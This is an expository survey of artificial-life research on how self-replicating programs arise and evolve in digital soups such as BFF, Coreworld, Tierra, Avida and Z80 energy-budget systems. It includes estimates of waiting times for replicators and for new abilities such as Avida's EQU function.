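Their detector places the candidate in the first half of a tape, fills the second half with random bytes and runs the tape. It then moves the contents of the second half to the front, adds fresh random bytes behind them and runs the tape again, for five runs in all. It repeats this chain with different random bytes and compares nine final tapes. The score is the lower of two counts, one for each half of the tape. Each count is the number of byte positions, out of 64, at which at least three of the tapes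 agree. In the first half, the bytes must also match the original candidate. The program at the front in the fifth run is a fourth-generation copy, so a program that reverses itself with every copy is back in its original order.

A program that scores 48 or more counts as a self-replicator. The cut-off is lower than 64 because some replicators leave unimportant bytes uncopied. Knierim and colleagues call it somewhat arbitrary, but say that any threshold above about 20 gives similar results. The detector misses programs that copy themselves to a shifted position. It can also give false positives. For example, a tape of two alternating byte values with a four-byte copier near the front scores 56, even though it moves its copier along by two positions each time and will eventually destroy itself.

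Over 100 runs, the first replicator appeared in the soup after an average of 2.5 million interactions. Each interaction can change two programs, so Knierim and colleagues count this as 5 million programs tested. When they instead tested random 64-byte programs, with all byte values equally likely, it took 29 million programs on average to find a replicator, nearly six times as many as in the soup. Replicators of length 15 in Avida are about as rare, at one in 17 million.

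Interaction appears to help so far, but the uniform random bytes used for comparison contain very few commands. The soup changes its own mix of bytes, as the 2024 runs had shown. Knierim and colleagues recorded how often the soup wrote each byte shortly before a takeover and drew random programs with those frequencies. Random search then needed only 1.7 million programs, a third as many as the soup.

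The soup might still help by finding a good mix of bytes. One test of this used a much cruder mix. Each byte had an equal chance of being a command or an inert byte, and all values within the chosen class were equally likely. This cut the search to 450,000 programs, about an eleventh of the number tested in the soup. Using this mix requires knowing which bytes are commands, but not what a replicator looks like, so it avoids the circularity of the biased typewriter in Avida, which took its frequencies from known replicators.

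Adding the byte value 64 to the commands reduced the figure to 94,000 programs, 53 times fewer than in the soup. Knierim and colleagues put the gain at roughly 25 times because they compared 94,000 with the number of interactions in the soup. In the dialect they used, the value 64 makes it easier for the heads to start 64 positions apart, at matching places in the two programs, and the copying loop then needs no alignment. The extra byte value is a bigger hint than the coin flip, since a person chose it with copying in mind.

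### A fairer comparison, by bytes changed

Random sampling might do better than the soup only because it changes more bytes at each step. Drawing a new program replaces all 64 bytes, whereas an interaction in the soup changed only 1 to 2 per cent of the bytes until shortly before takeover. Knierim and colleagues therefore tried a random walk, in which programs don't affect each other and every byte has a small chance of being redrawn before each test.

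| Chance of redrawing each byte | All values equally likely | Frequencies from the soup | Half commands | Half commands or 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 950 million | 35 million | 7.9 million | 1.9 million |
| 1 in 100 | 440 million | 19 million | 4.1 million | 990,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 200 million | 10 million | 2.1 million | 520,000 |
| Certain (a new program) | 29 million | 1.7 million | 450,000 | 94,000 |

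Each entry is the number of programs tested per replicator found; the figure for the soup is 5 million. The soup does better than the last comparison suggested when the random walk makes small changes. If the walk changes 1 per cent of the bytes and all values are equally likely, it needs 88 times as many programs as the soup. With the soup's own byte frequencies, it still needs two to four times as many at the rates of change seen in the soup, even though it has those frequencies from the start and the soup has to develop them. So interaction probably contributes something besides a better mix of bytes, perhaps by copying useful bytes together.

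The coin-flip mix removes that lead. It loses to the soup at a rate of half a per cent, beats it slightly at 1 per cent, and beats it by more than a factor of two at 2 per cent. With the value 64 included, the random walk beats the soup at every rate in the table. Knierim and colleagues conclude that random mutation with well-chosen frequencies is at least as good at finding BFF replicators as interaction. The table supports this conclusion as long as it is limited to well-chosen frequencies. They also say that they no longer consider interaction in BFF an effective model of how living things recombine genes, although they still think recombination is powerful in biology.

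Their result depends on mutation being able to reach every possible program. *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* (2025) describes a toy machine language in which the starting tape contains only three kinds of symbol. The replicator needs others, so sampling from the starting mix would never find it. A replicator becomes possible only after programs running on the tape have gradually changed its composition, so in such a system even the first replicator depends on interaction.

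### Blocking the build-up of complex code

If replicators form by symbiosis, as the laptop run seemed to show, then preventing pieces of code from combining should prevent replicators. Knierim and colleagues define a merger as the copying of two or more adjacent bytes that had not been copied together before. Mergers of earlier mergers form a family tree. A merger's depth is the number of levels beneath it in the tree, and its width is the number of distinct parents that contributed to it. The team limited either depth or width, and whenever an interaction exceeded the limit, the software restored both programs to their state before the interaction.

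The detector showed that replicators still emerged under such limits, contrary to an earlier finding that the limits stop them. They emerged only somewhat more slowly when the limit was as low as 2. The strictest setting forbade all copying, so bytes could change only through the commands that raise or lower them by one. Even then, replicators emerged in 40 per cent of runs within 50 million epochs.

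The limits did prevent takeover. Under the strictest setting this was inevitable, because a replicator that isn't allowed to copy can't spread. The milder limits are more informative because they show that code can become a replicator without a long history of combination. The symbiosis that Agüera y Arcas saw may well have happened in that run, but BFF replicators can arise without it.

### From first appearance to takeover

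Random search cannot fill a soup, however quickly it finds a replicator, because it runs each program alone, with no neighbour to write into. A replicator can take over only if programs interact, but those interactions can also destroy it. Most planted replicators had not taken over after 128 epochs, and Coreworld, which Rasmussen built in 1990, lost even the hand-written replicator it started with.

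The wait for takeover includes the wait for a first replicator and the wait for one that survives. Subtracting the 2026 figure from the 2024 figure would not separate the two, because the papers used different dialects of BFF. The 2024 dialect, called bff_noheads in the team's code, starts both heads at the first byte and has two copy commands. The main 2026 dialect, bff_selfmove, has one copy command, which also moves the reading head forward, so a copying loop needs fewer commands. Knierim and colleagues obtained very similar results in several dialects, which supports their comparison between the soup and random search but does not justify using one dialect's waiting time for another.

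These figures conflict when combined in a rough calculation. At one replicator per 2.5 million interactions, a soup of 2^17 programs would produce its first replicator after about 38 epochs and two or three more by epoch 128. If each had the planted replicator's 22 per cent chance of taking over, early takeovers would be common, but the 2024 team saw them in only 3 of 1,000 runs. Either replicators appear far less often in the 2024 dialect, or most programs that pass the detector spread much less well than the one the team planted.

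## Do evolved programs maintain themselves or only copy themselves?

The self-copying program planted in Coreworld disappeared because nothing protected it from its neighbours or its own copying errors. *Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) describes the system under the name VENUS. Its memory is a ring of 3,584 addresses, each holding one of ten kinds of instruction. Up to 220 pointers travel round the ring and execute the instructions they land on if the surrounding addresses hold enough of a resource that refills at a fixed rate. The MOV instruction copies another instruction to a new address and sometimes alters it. New pointers occasionally appear at random addresses.

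Rasmussen and colleagues planted a replicator of eight instructions that went through one copying cycle every 18 updates. More and more of its copies lost the ability to replicate. Some still had a working copying loop, but it copied a single instruction over and over, gradually overwriting the memory. They explain that the program stops replicating if any of its instructions changes or if a second pointer enters its code. Programs that people had written for Core War tournaments were also too brittle to survive.

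In one run with plentiful resources, a different kind of structure did last. Two large ones had formed after about 100,000 updates, or 18 million executed instructions. They consisted mainly of MOV and SPL, an instruction that creates an additional pointer. The MOV instructions mostly copied other MOV and SPL instructions, while the SPL instructions kept both kinds supplied with pointers, so disturbances in the mixture died away. The structures spread over neighbouring memory without ever copying themselves exactly. They maintained a mixture of instructions whose order could change, rather than a particular program.

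Another run ended with ADD instructions filling more than a third of the memory and only 78 pointers active. Runs with scarce resources produced no viable structures. A typical run executed 22 million instructions in about twelve hours, or roughly 500 per second, so the team could not repeat its experiments often.

### What Tierra does for its programs

Thomas Ray also started from a hand-written self-replicator, but his survived. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he contrasts the origin of life with the much later explosion of animal diversity. He hoped to reproduce the explosion, so he saw no need to wait for a first replicator. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes the changes he made so that Tierra's memory was safer than Coreworld's. With each change, the host (the software that runs the programs) took over a job that a program in Coreworld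 would have had to do for itself.

The host gives each Tierra program exclusive write access to its own block of memory and to one other block, where it builds its offspring. Other programs can read and execute its code but cannot change it. Ray compares this protection to a cell membrane, but a living cell has to build and repair its membrane, while the host provides the program's protection.

Ray also made the language more tolerant of mutation. Core War instructions carry numbers, such as the distance of a jump, and if every combination counts as a separate instruction, there are about 10^11 of them. Tierra has 32 instructions, none of which carry numbers. To jump, a program specifies a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and the host searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern. The host can therefore still find the target after other code has shifted it, and the program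 only has to keep the two patterns intact.

The third job is removal. When programs fill about 80 per cent of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts deleting them from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom. A program moves up when it makes errors and down when it successfully executes certain difficult instructions, so faulty programs tend to be deleted early and old ones are deleted eventually. Without the reaper, the memory would fill up and copying would stop.

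Ray's host still damages programs by flipping one random bit in memory for about every 10,000 instructions executed, which prevents any program from lasting forever. But this damage is slow compared with copying. The memory holds 300,000 bits and the ancestor occupies 400 of them, so the host executes an average of 7.5 million instructions between bit flips in any one program. With about 375 programs that each need 813 instructions per copy, each program could copy itself about 25 times in that interval. Early in a run, most programs copied themselves only once before the reaper removed them, so a program that repaired its own code would have gained almost nothing.

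Ray introduced all these changes together, so his experiments don't show which of them Tierra needed. He acknowledges that his first design worked, so he doesn't know which features are essential.

### How fast Tierra's programs evolved

The ancestor has 80 instructions, 48 of which only form patterns for jumps and searches. It executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later copy. Starting from one ancestor, the programs filled the memory after executing about 400,000 instructions.

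Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions. One kind has 45 instructions and no copying code, so it copies itself by executing the copying code of a nearby program, which the write protection allows. Flipping a single bit in the ancestor can produce this parasite, because it turns the pattern that marks the copying code into the one that marks the end of the program. The altered program then measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those into its offspring.

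Parasites appear about as early as expected by chance. In three million instructions, the ancestor and its descendants make about 3,700 copies. At the usual error rates, copying and background damage together flip between 400 and 600 bits in that time. The ancestor has only 400 bits, so any particular one-bit change should occur about once.

Programs resistant to parasites also evolved, most of them 79 instructions long. Ray tested one such program by placing a parasite between two copies of it, and the parasite soon died out. The same parasite survived indefinitely with the ancestor as host. A later parasite of 51 instructions could exploit the resistant programs. Programs then evolved that captured the parasites' processors. A parasite that executed their copying code ended up with their address and length in its registers, and from then on copied them instead of itself.

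This drove the parasites to extinction, and the surviving programs became more dependent on one another. Programs of 61 instructions evolved that could copy themselves only next to similar programs, because each relied on a neighbour to pass on its jumps. Cheats of 27 instructions then got between them and intercepted the jumps. Ray gives no separate time for resistance or for the later steps, but the whole sequence took a billion executed instructions. At the ancestor's pace, that is about 3,300 rounds of copying, compared with about ten for the first parasites.

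Resistance to parasites counts as self-maintenance under competition, since it reserves a program's running time for producing its own offspring. Some programs came to depend partly on their neighbours, which allowed their code to be shorter. Both changes spread because they led to more copies.

Ray also measured how much more efficient copying became when the host favoured small programs. The best replicator had 22 instructions and needed 146 steps per copy instead of 839, a 5.75-fold improvement. Most of this came from the program being 3.6 times shorter, while steps per copied instruction fell by a factor of only about 1.6. Programs reached their final size, between 22 and 30 instructions, after as few as 300 million executed instructions, which took a few hours. A modern processor that simulated 100 million Tierra instructions per second would need three seconds.

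In another run, which lasted 15 billion instructions, a program evolved a technique that programmers call loop unrolling. A copying loop spends part of its time checking whether it has finished and jumping back to its start. The evolved program copied three instructions per pass instead of one, which spread that overhead over three copies. It needed six steps per copied instruction, compared with ten for its ancestor. Ray examined the run only at its end, so the technique took at most 15 billion instructions to evolve. The program had also acquired a way to double its share of the processor, a rare example of a digital organism increasing its own supply of a resource.

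### How much copying error a program can survive

Ray compared eight mutation rates, each half the one before. Copying improved fastest when mutations affected a quarter of all programs per generation. When they affected half or more, the population became unstable and often died out.

The chemist Manfred Eigen had described a limit of this kind in 1971, now known as the error threshold. Suppose a program makes σ copies in the time that its average competitor makes one, and each copy is free of errors with probability Q. In every round, the number of exact copies then changes by a factor of σQ relative to the competitors, if the rare mutations that recreate the original are ignored. The exact program persists only if

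σQ > 1, where Q = (1 − μ)^L.

Here μ is the chance of an error per copied instruction and L is the number of instructions. For Tierra's ancestor, with L = 80 and one error per 1,000 instructions, Q = 0.999^80 ≈ 0.92, so the ancestor's advantage must be at least 1/0.92, or about 1.08. A program that copies itself twice as fast as its competitors could have up to about 690 instructions at that error rate. With one error per 100 instructions, the limit would fall to 69, and the ancestor would be too long.

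If a quarter of the copies have mutations, Q is 0.75 and the required advantage is 1.33. If half do, the required advantage is 2, and few programs in a crowded memory are likely to have that much advantage over their mutants. But the formula describes how one exact program loses out to its mutants, whereas Ray's populations sometimes lost the ability to copy altogether. To avoid extinction, a program must leave more than one working copy in its lifetime, on average. The reaper makes this easier when numbers fall, because it stops deleting programs once there is free memory, which gives the survivors time to make more copies. This may be why some of Ray's populations survived even at the highest mutation rates.

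The formula also counts every error as a loss, though many mutations don't affect how a program works. A program that tolerates more mutations can lose its exact sequence and still leave working descendants. At a high mutation rate, that tolerance can matter more than how fast the program copies itself.

For example, suppose one program makes three copies in the time that another makes two. Nine in ten mutations destroy the fast program, but only four in ten destroy the slow one. With an average of U mutations per copy, the numbers of working copies are

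fast: 3 × e^(−0.9U), slow: 2 × e^(−0.4U).

At 0.5 mutations per copy, the fast program leaves 1.9 working copies and the slow one 1.6. At 1.5 mutations per copy, the fast program leaves 0.8 and the slow one 1.1. The slow program leaves more working copies once the rate exceeds about 0.8 mutations per copy.

Wilke, Wang and colleagues tested this idea in Avida (*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, 2001). They evolved 40 pairs of populations, each pair from a different ancestor, with one population in each pair mutating at four times the rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the dominant program from the high-mutation population. The team then had the two programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the faster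 program won at low rates and the slower one won once the rate was high enough.

The word "flattest" refers to a map in which height stands for copying speed and neighbouring points differ by one mutation. The slower programs occupied lower but flatter ground, so a mutation slowed them less. This robustness protects a lineage because more of its mutated offspring can still copy themselves, but it doesn't require any program to detect or repair damage. Cicala and colleagues' Z80 soup had no such trade-off between speed and robustness, because the copiers that displaced the fragile early ones were also shorter.

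### Programs that run on an energy budget

In Tierra and Avida, the host gives every program running time. In *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026), programs use up energy as they run. Each run starts with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of Z80 machine code. Every program receives 24 units of energy per epoch and can store up to 255. The software then joins the programs in pairs, each pair sharing a 64-byte ring, and gives each program its own virtual processor.

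Each instruction uses one unit of energy. A program's chance of executing the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy, so a program with 150 units whose partner has 50 starts with a 75% chance. To replicate, a program has to overwrite its partner's half of the ring. Because a person can write a replicator in 11 bytes, Jha and colleagues regard 24 units per epoch as enough for replication with some energy left over.

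An added instruction, STEAL, creates a social dilemma. A program that steals 16 units of energy from its partner gains only 12.8, and the rest is lost. Stealing gives a program more energy in the short run, whatever its partner does, but if both steal equally, both end up with less than if neither had stolen.

Self-replicators evolved from random bytes, and STEAL stayed rare in the main experiments, even when the software paired programs at random. Jha and colleagues call programs that don't steal "cooperative", but these programs still overwrite their partners. In one recorded encounter, a program without STEAL overwrote its partner's stealing code while the partner was still executing it, then copied itself into the same space.

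The main runs lasted 6 million epochs, with ten repetitions and 256 processor cores for each run. Six million epochs contain about 4.9 × 10^10 pairings. The energy supply also limits the number of instructions:

16,384 × 24 × 6,000,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10^12.

This is about 220 times as many as in the Avida run used earlier to compare the clocks. Jha and colleagues chose runs long enough for the populations to settle, so replication and the avoidance of stealing took at most 6 million epochs to evolve.

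### Why stealing stayed rare

Jha and colleagues' main explanation is that thieves starve before they finish copying themselves. Let ε be the energy each program receives, L the number of operations needed for a copy, δ the amount taken per theft and α the share of it that reaches the thief. If a thief steals with every operation, each one drains 1 + (1 − α)δ from the pair. The thief runs out of energy before completing its copy if

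2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ).

With ε = 24, L = 11 and α = 0.8, this happens when each theft takes more than about 17 units. In an experiment without mutation, stealing fell sharply when the amount per theft rose from 16 to 32, which fits this prediction fairly well. The formula leaves out energy the programs saved from earlier epochs.

Starvation alone doesn't explain why thieves remained a minority on average in a broader set of runs. In these runs, Jha and colleagues made STEAL easier to evolve and varied both the amount taken and the share that reached the thief. Thieves made up 7.5 per cent of the population when each theft took 24 units but 30 per cent when it took 64, where starvation should have been more severe. The share that reached the thief had no clear effect.

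The timing of replication may matter more. In a simpler model with fixed strategies, Jha and colleagues changed only the order of events. Thieves took over when energy after the encounter decided which program replicated, because the energy they had just stolen counted, but cooperative programs took over when the decision used energy from before the encounter. In a further Z80 experiment, where the program with more energy always ran first and each theft took 16 units, stealing spread through much of the population. The avoidance of stealing therefore depends on particular rules, and changing who acts first can reverse it.

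### Earning energy and depending on others

In the runs described so far, programs had to budget their energy but did not have to obtain it. Jha and colleagues changed this in a set of runs that lasted 10 million epochs. Programs received free energy only when their reserves were low, which in the strictest runs meant below a quarter of the maximum. They could earn more by adding numbers. In the solo task, a program added a constant to its own input, and in the joint task, it added its partner's input to its own.

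Two programs earned 144 units each if both solved the joint task and 120 each if both solved the solo task. If they chose differently, the solo solver earned 168 and the joint solver only 48. Despite this risk, the programs most often evolved to solve the joint task. They solved fewer tasks when free energy was more plentiful. Success at the joint task fell sharply when programs could no longer read their partner's input directly and had to evolve a way to share inputs.

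Within one run, these programs could replicate, budget energy and do work that increased their energy supply. But this work contributed more to growth than to survival. A program that ran out of energy stopped, but its bytes stayed in memory and it received a new ration. It disappeared only if mutation or another program changed it.

Replicators could also come to depend on the conditions in which they evolved. In one variant without stealing, each operation used energy from the owner of the memory, regardless of which processor carried it out. Some programs evolved to run the copying code in their partner's half of the ring, which used the partner's energy instead of their own. Jha and colleagues later added replicators from this variant to fresh random soups, at 1 per cent of the programs. Those that had evolved with plentiful energy and random partners broke down into unstable two-byte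 copiers that garbled the code around them. Those that had evolved among fixed neighbours, or with very little energy, could still take over.

Fixed neighbours also helped when some places received much more energy than others. Populations with random pairing stayed simple and poor in energy, but on a grid where programs met only their neighbours, efficient replicators emerged first in the rich areas and later spread into the poor ones.

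### Patterns that repair themselves

Search can also find patterns that restore themselves after damage, if the experimenter makes this a goal. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) found such patterns in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, known as Sensorimotor Lenia. Lenia is a cellular automaton whose cells hold continuous values instead of just 0 or 1. At each step, a cell's value changes according to a weighted average of the cells around it. Unlike a program in memory, a pattern lasts only if the update rule keeps recreating it.

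The team searched for update rules and starting patterns that would produce a compact moving shape. The software set a target position, started from the earlier result closest to it, and used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the settings in the direction that reduces the error. It gradually made the targets harder to reach and added obstacles that disrupted any pattern touching them. The resulting patterns could collide with an obstacle, deform, recover their shape and move on. Many also withstood kinds of disturbance that were absent from the search.

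The same pattern recovers after damage, which is stronger evidence of individual self-maintenance than a growing number of copies. But Hamon and colleagues set the goal, and their software decided which candidates to keep and how to improve them. The patterns did not compete to leave offspring, so the study gives no estimate of how long selection by survival would take to produce self-repair.

### Where the results stand on the three degrees

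Copying, repair and supply, the three degrees of self-maintenance, don't have to evolve in that order. The mixture in Coreworld and the patterns in Lenia recovered from damage without making exact copies, while most Tierra programs copied themselves well but made no repairs.

| Experiment | Persistence through copying | Resistance or repair | Supply of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreworld, planted replicator | Only briefly | None; one changed instruction stops it | Uses a resource that refills by itself |
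| Coreworld, MOV and SPL mixture | Spreads without exact copies | The mixture recovers from noise | Uses a resource that refills by itself |
| Tierra | Yes | Resists parasites; the host protects the code | Host provides it; one program doubled its share |
| Avida at high mutation rates | Yes | Offspring tolerate mutations | Host provides it |
| *Tapes Together Strong* | Yes | Some programs overwrite attackers | Programs budget energy and can earn more |
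| Sensorimotor Lenia | Not required | Individual patterns recover their shape | None needed |

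## How long does selection take to build a new ability?

Tierra's programs became much more efficient copiers within a few hundred million instructions, but their ancestor could already copy itself. A new ability is harder to evolve because selection can't improve something that no program does yet. Lenski and colleagues measured how often populations evolve one in the Avida experiment used earlier to compare the clocks. Each population started with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could only replicate. It then had about 15,900 generations to evolve EQU, a function that marks where two strings of bits match.

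Avida's only logic instruction is nand, which writes a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five nands, more than any of the other eight rewarded functions, plus instructions that read the inputs, store intermediate results and write the answer. The shortest EQU program the team could write has 19 instructions, without any code for copying. An answer with one of its 32 bits wrong earns no reward.

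### What happens without the simpler rewards

When all nine functions earned extra running time, 23 of 50 populations (46 per cent) evolved EQU. The team then removed the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions at a time, and ran ten populations under each of the 36 resulting schemes. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations (34 per cent), and at least once under every scheme. This rate is lower than the original, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

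When only EQU earned a reward, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though they tested more programs on average (21.5 million) than the populations with all nine rewards (12.2 million).

If every new program has the same chance of being the first to perform EQU, 23 successes in the 50 runs with simpler rewards correspond to about one per 20 million programs. The 50 runs without those rewards tested more than a billion programs without success, so their rate was probably below one in 360 million (at 95 per cent confidence). The simpler rewards therefore made the search at least 18 times as fast. The true factor could be far larger, because the 50 failures are also consistent with success being practically impossible without those rewards.

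The smaller genomes in these runs may explain part of the difference, because they leave less room for new code. In the successful runs, genomes usually grew before EQU evolved.

The simpler functions served as stepping stones, meaning abilities that selection preserves and from which a harder one can be reached in a few mutations. The parents of the first EQU programs already performed four to eight of these functions, with a median of seven. None of these functions was essential, because each was missing in at least one parent.

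Lenski and colleagues considered the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediates, and replied that evolutionary theory requires them. This is a good defence of Darwin's explanation of complex organs, but it doesn't mean the measured speed applies generally, because people chose nine related functions and made the rewards rise with difficulty. The 36 schemes show that the choice didn't have to be exact, but the runs with a single reward show that some such choice was necessary at this scale.

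### The route one population took

In one successful population, the team traced the ancestry of the program that was most common at the end. EQU first appeared in this lineage after 27,450 updates, which is about 4,400 generations at the ancestor's pace and 3 × 10^9 executed instructions. Only 111 births along the way produced an offspring that differed from its parent. Of these changes, 45 increased fitness, 48 had no effect on it and 18 reduced it. Thirteen of the beneficial changes added a logic function the parent lacked, and six of those also removed a simpler function.

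The first EQU program had 60 instructions. When the team replaced them one at a time with an instruction that does nothing, 35 of the replacements destroyed EQU. Of those 35 instructions, 27 had arisen by mutation since the ancestor, and all but one were already in place before the final mutation. Twenty-two of the 35 also contributed to simpler functions. A single mutation could produce EQU only because selection had already preserved most of the necessary code for its role in those simpler functions.

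Two of the harmful changes cut fitness by more than half. One disrupted copying, and the next mutation in the lineage undid the damage. The other, at step 110, destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had this genotype, but a single further mutation turned it into the first program that could perform EQU. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, the team reversed it in that program, which could then no longer perform EQU.

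Across the 23 successful populations, EQU took between 51 and 721 steps, although in principle 16 mutations would have been enough. In three of them, EQU depended on a mutation that had been harmful one step earlier.

### How long chance alone would take

A short calculation shows why intermediates make such a difference. At Avida's error rate, with 25 possible replacements for each instruction, a given substitution has a chance of 0.0025/25 = 10^−4 per copy. With 3,600 births per generation, it appears somewhere in the population about every three generations. If an ability needs k given substitutions in the same birth, the average wait is

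1 / (3,600 × 10^(−4k)) generations.

A given pair of substitutions would take about 28,000 generations to occur together, so 43 per cent of the runs would contain it. A given set of three would take about 3 × 10^8 generations, and only one run in 17,500 would contain it. The 16 mutations that could in principle have produced EQU would take about 3 × 10^60 generations.

If each of the 16 mutations instead doubled fitness on its own, each would appear within about three generations and need about 12 doublings to fill the population, so all 16 would take roughly 240 generations. The real figure would be higher, because some mutants die out before they spread and offspring on Avida's grid only reach neighbouring cells. The traced lineage took about 4,400 generations, which is far closer to this estimate than to the wait for 16 simultaneous mutations.

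The formula for simultaneous mutations leaves out programs that carry only the first of two changes and survive long enough to acquire the second. In a comment on the experiment, Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, estimate how often this happens when the first change is harmful. A mutation that reduces fitness by a share s persists for about 1/s generations. If the two changes arise at rates μ1 and μ2, helpful pairs therefore arise at a rate of about

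μ1 × μ2 / s

per birth. With μ1 = μ2 = 10^−4 and 3,600 births per generation, a given pair whose first half cuts fitness by 50 per cent arises about once in 14,000 generations, or roughly once per run. The harmful mutation that led to EQU was therefore much less of a fluke than it seems.

If the first change is neutral, the expected share of the population carrying it grows by 10^−4 per generation. After t generations, the expected number of organisms that have acquired both changes is 3,600 × 10^−8 × t²/2, which reaches one after about 240 generations.

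| Given changes needed | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|
| One | 3 |
| Two, the first neutral | About 240 |
| Two, the first costing 3 per cent of fitness | 830 |
| Two, the first costing 50 per cent of fitness | 14,000 |
| Two in the same birth | 28,000 |
| Three in the same birth | 3 × 10^8 |

The waits in the table are for particular changes, but many changes can produce the same ability. If any of a hundred pairs of changes would produce it, the wait for the first one to appear is a hundred times shorter. The substitutions that completed EQU in the 23 populations introduced 10 of the 26 possible instructions, and other populations gained EQU through insertions or deletions.

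Barton and Zuidema ask whether the time to evolve EQU could be predicted from mutation rates and fitnesses. A prediction would require the number of routes to EQU, which nobody has counted, and the fitness of the programs along them. Barton and Zuidema say that we can use population genetics to calculate how a population moves across a known fitness landscape, but not to find the landscape itself.

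They also point out that Avida's mutation rate is high, and that pairs of this kind would rarely become established in most real organisms. Because the rate depends on the product of μ1 and μ2, making both mutation rates a thousand times lower would make the wait a million times longer in a population of the same size. Avida's high mutation rate wouldn't necessarily last if it could evolve. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* reports that mutation rates free to evolve typically settle at a low value on rugged landscapes, where valleys of lower fitness separate many peaks.

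### How the wait grows with the length of the code

The wait for a new function can grow exponentially or only polynomially with the length of the sequence. A polynomial wait might grow with the cube of the length, so doubling the length would make the wait eight times as long. An exponential wait is multiplied by a constant factor with every few letters added, and soon exceeds any available time. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, worked out when each case applies to a sequence of length L written in the four letters of DNA.

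One model starts with a target surrounded by a flat landscape, where selection favors no sequence over another until the population reaches the target. The target is broad, including every sequence that differs from an ideal one in at most a certain fraction of positions. New mutations arise one at a time and either spread through the population or disappear.

Suppose i positions are wrong. A mutation at a correct position always makes things worse, while a mutation at a wrong one picks the correct letter only one time in three. Moves away from the ideal sequence are therefore more common than moves towards it by a factor of

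3(L − i) / i.

When 500 positions in a sequence of length L = 1,000 are wrong, a random change is three times as likely to add an error as to fix one. The two are equally likely only at 750 wrong positions, which is also the average for a random sequence. A population that drifts closer to the target therefore tends to drift back.

As a result, the expected wait grows polynomially with sequence length if the target includes sequences with three quarters of their positions wrong, and exponentially if the target is any narrower. Even a target that tolerates errors in half the positions covers only about one in 10^64 sequences of length 1,000, and its share falls tenfold for every 16 letters added. For comparison, bacteria dividing every 20 minutes for 3.5 billion years would go through about 10^14 generations.

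Running many searches in parallel helps little when they all start far from the target. If one search needs 10^64 generations, a billion independent searches still need about 10^55. Chatterjee and colleagues cite results that recombination shortens the wait by at most a factor proportional to the sequence length, L. Scattering targets at random helps only if there are enormous numbers of them. For replicators in Avida, the relevant length is short because only a few instructions have to be right.

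Selection can reverse the drift if partial solutions are useful. In slides on the same model, *Time scales of evolutionary trajectories w.r.t sequence length*, Pavlogiannis (2014) considers a population of N in which each correct position multiplies fitness by r. The factor above is then divided by r^(N−1). For N = 3,600 and an advantage of only 0.1 per cent per correct position, r^(N−1) is about 36, and moves towards the ideal sequence stay more common than moves away from it until 92 per cent of the positions are correct. But if partial solutions become useful only once half the positions are correct, a random sequence starts with too few correct positions for selection to help, and the wait to reach enough is again exponential.

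In the theory, there are two ways to avoid the exponential wait. One is to start close to the target repeatedly, as when an organism keeps producing spare copies of a gene that does something similar. If every copy starts k mutations away, about L^(k+1) attempts are enough, which is a billion for L = 1,000 and k = 2. Most copies drift away, but a steady supply makes it very likely that one succeeds. An Avida population that performs several simpler functions is in a similar position, since each birth gives it another chance to turn existing code into EQU.

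The other way is to divide the problem. If a sequence of 1,000 letters consists of 100 pieces of 10 letters that evolve independently, and each piece stays fixed once found, finding each piece takes about 4^10, or a million, attempts. Finding the whole sequence in a single step would take 4^1000, or about 10^602, attempts.

These results describe how the wait grows with length but don't predict how long a particular ability takes to evolve. They also assume that mutations are rare enough for each to spread or die out before the next appears, but in Avida about 700 of the 3,600 births per generation carried a new mutation. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that coexisting mutant lineages act like parallel searches, so having many of them wouldn't remove an exponential wait.

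### When the way up is too long

Selection can take a long time to reach a local peak, meaning a sequence that no single mutation can improve, even when every step towards it is an improvement. Biologists traditionally assumed that populations reach such peaks quickly. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, calls fitness landscapes "easy" if they do and "hard" if interactions between mutations prevent populations from reaching a peak in any reasonable time.

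Interactions between positions can lengthen the route to a fitness peak, even in a sequence of three positions that are each 0 or 1. Suppose fitness rises along the path 000, 001, 011, 111, 110, and every other sequence is unfit. The peak differs from the start in two positions, but the only uphill route takes four steps, because a population must pass through 111 to reach 110. The longest routes of this kind grow exponentially with sequence length. If the sequence is long enough, a population on such a route would improve at almost every opportunity and still be far from the peak after a billion steps.

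*Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a common way to represent both easy and hard landscapes, in which fitness is a sum of scores for combinations of values. On the hard ones, evolution cannot reach any local peak in polynomial time. This obstacle differs from the flat landscape of Chatterjee and colleagues, where populations fail because selection gives them no direction.

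A population on a hard landscape can keep improving indefinitely, so it may gain useful abilities without ever reaching a peak. Kaznatcheev sees this as a way for open-ended evolution to occur on a finite landscape. He proposes candidates for hard landscapes from single genes to complex organisms, but says that how common they are in nature is an open empirical question. The Avida runs don't show how common they are in software either, because EQU could evolve long before a population got near a peak.

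### Programs that evolve copying and arithmetic together

Avida's populations began with a hand-written replicator, so they only had to evolve logic. In the Z80 soup of Cicala and colleagues, programs start as random bytes and have to evolve both a way to copy themselves and a way to solve a mathematical task. The soup holds 2^19 (524,288) programs of 32 bytes each, divided equally among 32 niches. The task in each niche is a different polynomial, such as 2n, n² + n or n³. Of these tasks, 18 are linear, 10 are quadratic and 4 are cubic. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction.

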